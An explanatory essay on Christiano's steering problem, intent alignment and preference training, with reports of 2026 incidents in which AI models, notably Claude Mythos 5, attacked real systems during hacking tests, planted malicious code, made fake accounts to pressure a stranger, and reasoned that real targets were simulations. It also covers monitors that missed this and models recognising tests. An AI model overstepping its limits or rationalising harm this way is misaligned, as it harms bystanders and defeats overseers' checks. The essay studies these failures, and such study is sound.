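The remaining option is to maximize the organizers' satisfaction, which requires measuring it. If 500 people attend, interviewing each for half an hour would take 250 hours and add a lot to the cost of the conference. A form with one question is cheap, but the AI could raise the score by serving free wine just before the forms are handed out, whether or not anyone had learned anything. As Christiano puts it, "we'll get what we measure". He points out that delegation is often hard even between people, and much easier when the person doing the work cares about the outcome.

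One way to avoid the problem is to leave decisions to people and use AI only as an assistant. Christiano thinks this is the right approach while AI systems are limited, but he expects problems as they improve. If a million people had to oversee a trillion machines, each person would be responsible for a million of them. Some decisions would be too fast for people to review, as if engineers had to approve individual Google searches. Others would be too difficult to follow, as if an undergraduate had to supervise a team of world-class physicists. Organizations that dropped human oversight would tend to outcompete those that kept it.

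It might also be hard to stop delegating work to AI. Christiano told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021) that people may have no good way to opt out if nothing else does the work as efficiently. In the 2014 document, he imagined automated corporations that pay people to protect them, campaign for policy changes, and remain in place after they have stopped serving anyone's interests.

### Would unlimited computation help?

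Christiano's most extreme black box can run any algorithm in a single step. It could play perfect chess by examining every possible game, but he writes that it is "not immediately clear" how to use it to solve the steering problem.

In the conference example, the box could search every possible plan and return the best one, but only if someone supplied a formula for ranking the outcomes. It could also find a perfect model of a human organizer, and would then run the conference exactly as well as that organizer. If the plans are ranked by the satisfaction form, more computing power makes matters worse, because a more thorough search is more likely to find a plan that raises the score without improving the conference.

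The programmer would like to write "run a good conference" and have the machine interpret the words as people do. Hugh-level boxes must in some sense understand language, since a reinforcement learner with Hugh's abilities could work out what its instructions meant and when it would be rewarded, but it would use that understanding to get the reward. Christiano wants a program whose *goal* is stated in human concepts. Nobody can say formally what it would take for a program to acquire those concepts, so the programmer cannot specify what the box should compute.

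This claim is about what people know how to do, and it doesn't prove that the problem is unsolvable. Christiano himself soon made proposals that weaken the claim.

### A solution for a question-answerer

*The state of the steering problem*, a later post by Christiano, gives his best proposal for each kind of black box. He is most confident about the one that can answer any precisely posed question, for which he thinks he has a "reasonable candidate solution".

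*Safe AI from question-answering* describes an AI that, before each action, asks a question-answering box what its user would choose after thinking about the situation at great length, and then does that. To make the question precise, the programmer defines the user as a mapping from inputs to outputs, specified by examples of the user's behaviour and a rule for learning from them. The programmer also defines thinking "at great length" by describing a simulated environment in which the user could deliberate for as long as necessary, perhaps developing new sciences along the way. The box estimates how the simulation would turn out without anyone running it, much as a mathematician can have a good idea whether a conjecture is true without having proved it.

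Christiano proves, with some simplifying assumptions, that this design makes full use of the box. Call the design A, and suppose that another AI, B, would get better results by the user's own considered judgement, on a scale from 0 to 1. Imagine that there are only three decisions:

| Who decides | Value of the result | Change |
|---|---|---|
| A makes all three | 0.50 | |
| B makes the first, A the rest | 0.60 | +0.10 |
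| B makes the first two, A the last | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| B makes all three | 0.80 | +0.25 |

The changes add up to B's total advantage of 0.30. Christiano assumes that the deliberating user chooses randomly between two actions, and that the difference between the actions' probabilities equals the difference between their values. So at each decision, the probability that the user sides with B minus the probability that the user sides with A equals the change in the table. Averaged over the three questions, B is right 10 percentage points more often than A. An AI can therefore beat this design only if it is also better at answering questions.

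The theorem shows that the design wastes none of the box's ability, but not that the deliberation would lead to good conclusions. Nobody can run the deliberation to check. The simulated user's life would be nothing like the real user's, and the simulated user might notice and start behaving erratically. There is also no way to produce training examples of the right kind. Christiano expected that if the design failed, it would fail harmlessly, by not working.

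With this proposal, we would also know what to ask a box that can run any algorithm instantly. It could carry out the user's deliberation in full, though the answer might still not be what the user really wants.

### A solution for a predictor

A predictor receives a series of observations and predicts the next one. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano uses one to approximate what he calls a person's considered judgment. The person gets a few days to answer a question, with the help of an oracle that instantly answers any other question. The oracle gives the answers the same person would have reached in a few days with the same oracle.

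Suppose the question is whether White can win from a given chess position. The person lists White's possible moves, asks the oracle whether White can still win after each one, and answers yes if the oracle says yes to at least one. The oracle's answers come from the same procedure applied one move later, and so on until checkmate. So the person can give a perfect answer after looking only one move ahead.

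If J(Q) is the oracle's answer to a question Q, and Rᴶ(Q) is the person's answer after consulting J, then J represents the person's considered judgement when

J(Q) = Rᴶ(Q) for every question Q.

A theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees that at least one such J exists if its answers can be partly random. In Christiano's program, the predictor serves as J. It usually predicts the person's answer, and the program acts on the prediction. One time in a hundred, the person also works through a training question with the predictor's help, and the answer goes into the record from which the predictor learns.

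His first version used random strings of symbols as training questions. Almost all of them would be gibberish, so a predictor could be right 99.999 percent of the time and still get every meaningful question wrong. In the second version, the predictor generates training questions like the ones it has to answer in use.

People can supervise many decisions this way. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano suggests a 0.001 percent probability of consulting the overseer on any given decision. A system that made a million decisions a day would then consult its overseer about ten times, and the overseer could spend an hour or more on each case. For all other decisions, the system would act on its prediction of what the overseer would have said.

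*The state of the steering problem* calls this solution "promising but unsatisfying". Its advantage over the previous proposal is that people can test it thoroughly and train the predictor on the questions that matter. Its main weakness is that it needs a very powerful predictor. The definition of considered judgement also has problems. An answer that somehow caused the person to repeat it in reply to every question would also satisfy the equation. A four-year-old with the same oracle would probably have no better views on economics than before. Christiano hopes adults are different because they know to ask how they should approach a question, but he offers no proof that this is enough.

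### A solution for a learner

*Steps towards safe AI from online learning* proposes making Hugh the overseer of a supervised or reinforcement learner. The learner proposes an answer or action, and in a small random share of cases Hugh scores it from −1 to 1. The learner's goal is to get high scores, which resembles the training from human feedback that developers use today. While deciding on a score, Hugh can ask the same learner further questions and check those answers too, down to a fixed depth.

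Hugh has several ways to judge work that he could not have done himself. If the AI designs a building, he can wait to see whether it stands up. If it writes a program too complicated for him to check, he can have another AI look for bugs and reward it for each real bug it finds. He can also ask what plan would have been better and compare the two, or have a second AI attack the argument for the first one's plan.

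*Challenges for safe AI from RL* lists what could go wrong. The learner has an incentive to find the answer that scores highest, which may differ from the best one. It might exploit Hugh's biases, threaten him, or take control of the computer that records the scores. Christiano's main defence is to have other AIs warn Hugh, assuming that pointing out a possible trick is easier than carrying it out. An AI could also become very good at gaining influence before it could explain its plans to people. In the worst case, people could not understand the most effective plan, the process that produced it, or the reasons for thinking it safe, so Hugh's scores would mean very little.

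Christiano considers this case the most important. In *Problem: safe AI from episodic RL*, he explains that any algorithm that does well in a range of real environments can probably also do well at reinforcement learning, so almost any powerful AI would provide this black box. Yet this is the case where he is least confident in his solution, which he calls only "superficially plausible", and he says he has little idea whether it would work.

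All three proposals define the right action by what people would say or do in suitable conditions. An AI built this way might have enough information to detect its overseer's mistake and still act on it. The alternative is to examine how people make decisions and infer what they really want. Inverse reinforcement learning, for example, treats a person's behaviour as the pursuit of a goal with some errors, and tries to infer the goal. Christiano finds this approach more appealing but does not see how to make it work even in principle. Given a perfect model of a person and unlimited computing time, he would still not know what algorithm could identify which of the person's statements were errors, and his own proposals do not solve this problem.

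He nevertheless found the steering problem much easier than he had expected. In *Recent AI safety work*, he drew the slightly discouraging conclusion that the problem therefore "fails to capture the hardest parts of AI safety".

### How intent alignment differs

The steering problem leaves out where the abilities come from. A black box does its task and nothing else, but the process that creates an ability may also create unwanted goals. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet people often choose to pursue other goals. *The state of the steering problem* raises the possibility that a reinforcement learner could likewise, at a key moment, pursue something other than its reward.

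Christiano's later work uses a different definition that does not assume ready-made abilities. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he calls an AI aligned with its operator if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do", where H now stands for the operator. Researchers often call this property intent alignment. It concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or skill. An assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned if the assistant believed the person liked apples. Knowing more about the person would improve the assistant's work without making the assistant more aligned.

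A system can therefore be intent-aligned without solving the steering problem. The tea robot might try to please its owner but use its abilities so poorly that Hugh would do far better with the same ones. The reverse also seems possible. A program that pursued only its reward could be as useful as Hugh, without trying to do what its overseers wanted, if they checked its work easily and well enough. Christiano considered this kind of delegation in 2014 and found no compelling way to make it work.

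*Iterated Amplification* (Christiano, 2018), a series of posts on one approach to alignment, opens with a shortened version of the steering problem and defines alignment in the second post. This order puzzled some readers. One objected that the rest of the series is about training a system from the ground up, whereas the steering problem is about making good use of a system that already has human-level abilities. Another found the post helpful anyway because it shows that "useful" is not as clearly defined as many other tasks. Both seem right, since the post explains well why the later work is needed but doesn't describe well what that work tries to do. Christiano noted that later posts had superseded most of the original document.

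One reader complained that the narrower definition excludes urgent problems, such as helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation by other AIs. Christiano replied that he wanted to separate these problems from alignment so that people could compare their importance, and that he did not think alignment was obviously more important.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that works like a brain, uses the word "steering" differently. In *Two subsystems*, last revised in 2026, the "Steering Subsystem" is the part of the brain that supplies rewards and innate drives, basically the hypothalamus and brainstem. Most of the rest of the brain learns from scratch. A squirrel's steering subsystem might reward it for burying nuts, and a person's for gaining social status. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to need an equivalent, which its programmers could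 fill with drives that no animal has, such as a drive to do whatever a human supervisor wants. That drive would come close to intent alignment, but he says nobody knows how to build it. The steering subsystem has no direct access to concepts the rest of the brain has learned, such as debt or soy sauce, so a designer who copied this arrangement could not simply attach a reward to the concept of what the supervisor wants.

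## How far can today's AI models be steered?

Christiano wanted a program that could replace a well-motivated human without much extra labour or significant side effects. To meet that standard, a present-day model has to understand an imprecise request, act on what it understood, and work reliably enough that nobody needs to watch it or check the results. In 2026, several models understood such requests but failed to act on what they understood.

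### Training on human preferences

A language model that has only been pre-trained tends to continue the text of a request instead of answering it. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI addressed this in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They used the judgements of about 40 contractors to turn GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, into InstructGPT.

In the first step, contractors wrote good answers to thousands of requests, and the model learned to imitate them.

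In the second step, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same request. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs, so a little work produces many comparisons. A separate network, the reward model, then learned to give each answer a score *r* that predicts these comparisons. It treats the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

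Training penalizes the reward model by the negative natural log of the probability it gave to the contractor's choice. Suppose someone asks for a tea recipe, and the reward model scores a recipe at 1.2 and a list of further requests for recipes at 0.2. The difference of 1 implies a 73 percent chance that the contractor will prefer the recipe. If the contractor prefers it, the penalty is 0.31. If not, the penalty is 1.31, and the training program changes the weights more.

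The third step is reinforcement learning. The model answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person reads these answers. Since the reward model only approximates the contractors' preferences, a long enough search will find answers that score well for bad reasons. The training program therefore subtracts a penalty when the model drifts too far from the one that came out of the first step:

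net reward = r(answer) − β × log(p_new / p_old)

Here p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the new and old models give to the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.3, an answer that scores 3.0 but has become 100 times more likely has a net reward of about 1.6, which is lower than the net reward of 2.0 for an answer that scores 2.0 and is no more likely than before.

This is similar to the proposal by Christiano, one of the paper's authors, for a learner whose overseer scores a small share of its actions. The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The larger model contained far more knowledge, so the smaller one's answers must have been preferred because it used its knowledge better. For the largest InstructGPT, the extra training took less than 2 percent of the computation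 used to pre-train GPT-3.

The comparison measures the contractors' preferences, and the contractors agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time. InstructGPT also accepted false premises. For example, it gave reasons when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating.

### Written principles

A ranking records which answer a contractor preferred but not why. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic proposed writing the reasons down as principles and having the model apply them. The model answers a harmful request, criticizes its answer against a principle, and rewrites it. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers. The model then picks the answer in each pair that better fits a principle, and developers use those choices to train a reward model. In the original version, people still supplied the comparisons about helpfulness.

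This avoids Christiano's difficulty with giving a program a goal stated in human concepts. Bai and colleagues could write "harmful" without defining it because the model had already learned how people use the word. However, the model still learns from a score, and a response can earn a high score without following the principle as intended.

Anthropic and OpenAI now publish long documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec also ranks instructions, so that OpenAI's own rules override those of a business using the model, which override those of the business's customers. Developers combine training on these documents with reinforcement learning on long tasks whose results a program can check, such as coding. This makes models much better at working alone, but it mostly rewards them for finishing. Anthropic therefore adds exercises that target the model's conduct.

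### What the newest models do well

Models now accept far vaguer requests than those the contractors wrote answers for. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI, asked Claude Fable 5.2 to do the most impressive thing it could, to start a profitable business, and to reconstruct the hardest humanities class in history. Mollick called the model "jagged AGI", meaning its abilities are very uneven. Early testers also praised its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.2, for understanding what they intended, but Mowshowitz notes that AI still writes these testimonials, so they are poor evidence.

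There is better evidence that models can carry out requests. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can do computer chores such as filling out forms, updating customer records and organizing a calendar. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra scored 72.6 percent and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes.

OpenAI also calls Astra its most aligned model. It tested Astra on computer tasks chosen to provoke bad behaviour, and Astra caused fewer misaligned outcomes than any other leading model in the comparison. The test left out the automatic reviews and requests for confirmation that OpenAI's products normally add. OpenAI also reports that Astra is more likely to respect limits that the user sets or the surroundings imply. The tea robot needed a similar ability, because its owner never mentioned the heirloom cup. But OpenAI was testing its own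 product, and a different test gave a much less favourable result.

Progress on ordinary office work has been quick. In February, Epoch's Anson Ho tried to have AI do his job, according to Hong and colleagues. The AI failed every task, and he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. By October, the best models were meeting about two-thirds of the requirements on a larger set of Epoch's tasks. The two sets of tasks differ, so these results don't measure the rate of improvement.

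A model that scores two-thirds can be very useful and still fall short of Christiano's standard. Suppose a report takes an employee ten hours to write. A model drafts it in minutes, but the reviewer doesn't know which sections contain mistakes, so they spend three hours checking all of it and two hours fixing what they find. The employer still saves five hours. But a well-motivated human's report might need only half an hour of review, so replacing the human with the model adds four and a half hours of checking and fixing.

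Hong found that even the two models at the top of Epoch's index of general capability fell short of its standard for employees. Models therefore still fail the third check on this kind of work, but it is less clear that steering is the cause. The steering problem compares a program with a human who has the same abilities, and a willing human who was equally bad at designing charts would also need someone to check their work.

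### Attacks on real targets

The clearest failures of steering happened in tests of hacking skill, where a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during such tests. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. The instructions also did not specify which systems were off limits. The models worked alone for 10 to 34 hours.

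Anthropic has studied three of the cases closely, and the models went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it and the fictional target shared a name. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Its main failure was hardly ever questioning its assumption.

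An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real. It wrongly concluded that it was inside a complete replica of the internet, and it stopped attacking once it discovered its mistake. In most of Anthropic's reruns the model kept attacking, so it may have been luck that it stopped the first time.

The third model, Claude Mythos 5, worried Anthropic most. It uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. Mythos 5 then used login details from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described all of this as a simulation.

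At first, Anthropic believed such statements. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September. When it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence without the history of the task, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Mythos 5 could therefore read the evidence correctly, but it read it differently during a task that it could finish only if the target was acceptable to attack. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and it describes the willingness to continue despite possible harm as recklessness.

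The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in July. It had deliberately given the models internet access and was running them without their usual safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the stranger into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

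It is hard to say how often models do this. They did it in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 records of tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found six runs with attacks, or about one in 23,500. Most of those tests probably had no open connection, which would explain much of the gap. Neither figure measures how often this happens in everyday use, where Anthropic thinks it is unlikely because nobody is asking for a cyberattack.

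### Knowing about harm and acting on it

Mythos 5 might be excused if it had misunderstood its situation, like the assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility directly in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*.

An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues at UK AISI took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's owner was a real person with no connection to the test. With each edited summary, they asked Mythos 5 in some runs whether continuing would harm a real person, and in others let it carry on with the task in a simulation with no internet connection.

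After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the summary also had a section with instructions not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

The last result is disturbing because the figure isn't zero, but the drop from 25 to three also shows that an explicit prohibition usually worked, while 16 facts that should have made it unnecessary did not. A well-motivated human who is told that the owner is a bystander doesn't need a separate order to leave the owner alone.

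Five other models (Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) also frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm a real person. Only the newer Opus 5.5 held back. The finding depends somewhat on the question's wording. When the models were simply asked whether the project's owner was real, the gap between their answers and actions was clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

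Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the models' reasons. For example, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the project's owner was an AI, although many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason, all of which supported the conclusion that the owner was simulated. If the mistakes were just careless, we would expect some to point the other way. Mythos 5 made more of these mistakes than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them either. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the runs that ended in an attack included any written reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

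Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets the task go ahead. Anthropic, which can inspect the training, found biased reasoning there, but the rate did not rise as training went on, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. Anthropic found no single cause, though adding more of its conduct exercises reduced the bias.

To see whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges that could tempt a model to attack an outsider. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code and, for the runs where it didn't, the main reason it gave in its written reasoning.

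| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
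| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros have different explanations. Opus 5.5 mostly treated the attack as wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly treated it as too difficult, so a more skilled model with GPT-5.5's inclinations might well have gone ahead.

Astra's 32 percent is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of the model. Part of the explanation may be that in 89 percent of its runs, Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, and it might behave differently if it thought the target was real. The attacks still broke its instructions. Office chores and hacking challenges also put very different pressures on a model, so good conduct in one is weak evidence of good conduct in the other.

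### Can the work go unchecked?

The newest Claude models do much better than Mythos 5 in these tests, but nobody knows how much of the improvement is real. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment in only 2 percent of the simulated challenges. Its successors did so far more often, and models that suspect such a test generally don't attack. The size of the improvement also depends on who measures it. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are at 1 percent or below in the table. In Anthropic's own reconstruction, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time, and the two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time.

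This makes the third check unusually hard. Before leaving a model unsupervised, people need to know how it behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it, and they can't learn that from tests it recognizes. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to game those tests. In its audits before release, Anthropic found no sign of what Mythos 5 would do.

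People could instead rely on monitoring. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the incidents, the new ones that can block an action as it happens worked reliably. Another kind, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the first sign of trouble there was outside the models' reasoning, when the security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems.

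In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic nevertheless argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It says the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, the expected harm from their known faults is low, and they are very unlikely to have a severe, undiscovered fault that shows up everywhere. If they have hidden faults that appear only in particular circumstances, the company thinks safeguards will probably prevent a catastrophe. One weakness Anthropic lists in this argument is that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

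METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the argument. The reviewers call their work relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge the reasoning but not check the evidence behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing.

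### Did language models solve the problem of specifying values?

Long before language models, writers on AI safety worried that nobody could state what people want precisely enough for a machine. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a device that makes wished-for outcomes happen. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far from it, and the device blows up the building and throws her body clear. The wisher can add that she must be alive, but then she may survive with terrible injuries. Each added condition still leaves others out, because the wish depends on nearly everything people care about.

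Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that GPT-4 had changed this picture. When asked whether the explosion grants the wish, GPT-4 answers no, and its judgements of other outcomes described to it are about as sensible as an ordinary person's. On Barnett's reading, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, had treated building a system that could judge outcomes this well as one of the main difficulties, and it turned out to be much easier than they had suggested. He did not claim that they had expected advanced AI to misunderstand people, or that alignment was solved.

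Yudkowsky and others replied that Barnett had misread them. They had been talking about making human values part of a machine's goals, and a machine can know about those values without having them as goals. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, had made this distinction in the title of a 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*.

On the first check, the evidence favours Barnett. Even the models that went on to attack could usually say that a real person would get hurt, and nobody had to define harm for them. On the second, the evidence favours the reply, and the experiment with the edited summaries supports it about as directly as any experiment could. But the evidence confirms only part of what the early writers feared. Their genie has a goal of its own and treats human wishes as irrelevant, whereas Anthropic found no sign that its models had any goal beyond the task they were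 given. Mythos 5 seemed to be cutting corners to finish its task, and an order not to attack stopped it most of the time.

Barnett's argument also has a practical side that the reply doesn't address. If a good judge of outcomes exists, developers can use it even if the agent doesn't care about its verdicts. The judge can supply rewards in training or act as a monitor that blocks bad actions, and both uses are now common. It then has to stay reliable when the agent's training favours whatever it approves, including its mistakes, and it may have to assess plans too complicated for people to check. The monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning failed under much less pressure. It accepted a bad argument that Mythos 5 had written while doing its task, even though Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight.

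## How are the two problems related?

When UK AISI's researchers asked Mythos 5 about its attack, it usually said that continuing would harm a real person. When they let it carry on, it attacked anyway. This model could identify the important fact without acting on it, but that doesn't settle whether the two abilities are separate in general. No single work seems to treat the two problems together, so their connection has to be pieced together from several literatures, including reinforcement learning, automated planning and moral philosophy, where the usual topics are side effects, proxy objectives or value alignment rather than steering.

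### What a goal leaves out

An effect axiom for taking a cup out of the cupboard mentions the cup but not the teapot, just as a request for tea mentions the tea but not the heirloom. In both cases, the designer would like to avoid writing out everything else. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) calls avoiding side effects "a version of the 'frame problem'" because an action can have many effects, and it is impractical to write a penalty for each bad one. For example, a housekeeping robot should clean the dining room without radically rearranging the furniture.

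Logicians replaced their long lists of frame axioms with a default, the common sense law of inertia. A designer could apply the same default to goals by telling the robot to leave alone whatever the goal doesn't mention, but the default works less well for goals than for beliefs.

Inertia is usually correct as a belief, because most things don't change when someone acts, but people often don't want the robot to pursue it as a goal. The owner doesn't mind if the kettle ends up warm, and would be glad if the robot wiped up a spill on the way. The robot can also correct a false belief by looking. If it wrongly assumes that the spoon is still in the cupboard, it will find out when it opens the door. It can't check a goal this way, because a camera can show that the heirloom is broken but not that the owner minds.

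The default also fails when the world changes by itself. A robot that loses points for every difference from the starting state has a reason to stop the owner from drinking the tea. Dario Amodei and colleagues gave a general warning of this kind in 2016, calling such a penalty "very naive".

### Planning around other agents

Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, tested this default, along with some better ones, in STRIPS planning, where an action changes only the facts it lists. They define a side effect as any change that a plan makes and the goal did not ask for. Their simplest method finds the plan with the fewest such changes:

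1. Once the plan has reached the goal, the planner takes a special "end" action, after which it can't use any ordinary actions.
2. It then has to account for every fluent that the goal doesn't mention. Recording an unchanged fluent is free, and recording a changed one costs 1.
3. The cheapest complete plan is therefore one with the fewest side effects.

This method treats all changes as equally bad. Klassen and colleagues propose instead counting how many goals the plan prevents other agents from achieving. The planner saves the state of the world when the robot finishes, lets the other agents try their goals from that state, and restores it between attempts.

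In one test, a robot truck has to reach a factory, and it leaves oil on every square it touches. Animals can't enter an oily square. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. The truck can clean up to three squares. An ordinary plan changed 17 facts that the goal didn't mention and blocked all three animal goals. The plan with the fewest changes altered 13 of these facts but still blocked all three goals, while the plan that took account of the animals blocked one.

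A plan that makes fewer changes can even do more harm. In another test problem, minimizing changes cut them from six to two but made a goal unachievable that the ordinary plan had left achievable. The number of changes also depends on which fluents the designer chooses, the choice Fodor complained about. If the designer includes a fact for each particle about whether it is a fridgeon, switching on the fridge changes all of those facts at once and counts as the worst side effect in the house.

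Protecting unmentioned facts also brings back some of the computational frame problem. Klassen and colleagues tripled the number of objects in a storage problem by adding irrelevant duplicates. The ordinary planner still needed 0.4 seconds. For the planner that minimized changes, preparation time rose from 0.9 to 49.8 seconds and planning time from 7.0 to 163.5 seconds. Better software might avoid much of this increase, because theirs lists every possible action in advance. But the sleeping dog strategy takes little computation because the program doesn't have to check unchanged facts, and a planner that has to keep those facts unchanged must take them into account.

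The method that protects other agents' goals needs a list of those goals, and it checks only what those agents could do immediately afterwards. Like all the methods, it also needs a description of the world that makes the right distinctions. If no fluent records whether a vase is broken, the planner can't plan to avoid breaking it.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues' method doesn't need a list of what anyone wants. It gives the agent some extra goals, which can be arbitrary, and penalizes actions that change how well the agent could pursue them. The reward for taking action *a* in state *s* becomes

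R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ / n) × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R is the reward for the task, n is the number of extra goals, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Qᵢ(s, a) is the reward the agent could expect on extra goal i if it took action *a* now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. ∅ stands for doing nothing.

Suppose λ is 0.3 and the tea robot has two extra goals, on which it could earn rewards of 5 and 4 if it did nothing now. Knocking the heirloom off the shelf to reach another cup earns 1.0 for the task but lowers the rewards it could earn on the extra goals to 2 and 3. The average change is 2, so the penalty is 0.6 and the net reward is 0.4. Setting the heirloom aside is slower and earns 0.9 for the task, but it lowers each of the extra rewards by 0.1. The penalty is then 0.03 and the net reward is 0.87, so the robot sets the heirloom aside.

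Because the formula compares acting with doing nothing, the robot loses no points for changes that would have happened anyway. The formula also penalizes gains in ability as much as losses, which discourages the robot from acquiring power it doesn't need. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) explains the hope that an agent that stays able to pursue random goals may also stay able to pursue the right one, so its designers can still correct it later.

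Turner first tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) in tiny grid worlds with a few dozen states. The 2020 experiments used SafeLife, which has billions of states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, where each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many neighbours are alive. An agent moves around the grid and earns rewards for building grey patterns or removing red cells. Green cells don't affect the reward, and the agent's side effects are the differences between the final green patterns and the ones that would have developed without the agent.

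The agent's only extra goal was close to meaningless. While the agent wandered at random for 100,000 steps, a network learned to compress each view of the grid into a single number, and the extra goal was to make that number high. The agent then spent a million steps learning how its actions affected this goal, and 3.9 million learning the task with the penalty in place.

The table compares training with AUP to the same training without a penalty. The last column describes a simple penalty for any difference from the starting state.

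| Task | Side effects with AUP | Reward with AUP | Simple penalty, compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build grey patterns | 28% as many | Higher | Also few side effects, less reward |
| Remove red cells | About 75% as many | Similar | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build, with more green cells | 63% as many | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build, while yellow cells appear at random | 39% as many | 11% higher | Usually no reward at all |

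In the first three tasks, little changes unless the agent acts, so the simple penalty protected the green cells well. In the last task, the world keeps changing, and the agent with the simple penalty wandered erratically. Inertia is therefore a reasonable default for a goal only in a world that mostly stays still. AUP, by contrast, reduced side effects in all four tasks.

Turner and colleagues suspect that one arbitrary goal is enough because destroying a pattern makes many different goals harder to achieve. Much of what people value is probably like this. A broken cup, for example, is useless for almost everything. But a robot that reads its owner's private letters while looking for the sugar can still achieve nearly every goal it could before, so the penalty would be very small. Klassen and colleagues add that a tall robot can put an object on a high shelf without losing access to it, even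 though shorter people can no longer reach it. Turner and colleagues also found that the agent stopped moving when they raised λ, the strength of the penalty, far enough.

### Optimizing an incomplete goal

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves what can happen if nothing protects the things a goal omits. In its model, people want more of each of several attributes of the world, but they give a robot a proxy objective that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, and the robot pushes its score as close to the maximum as it can.

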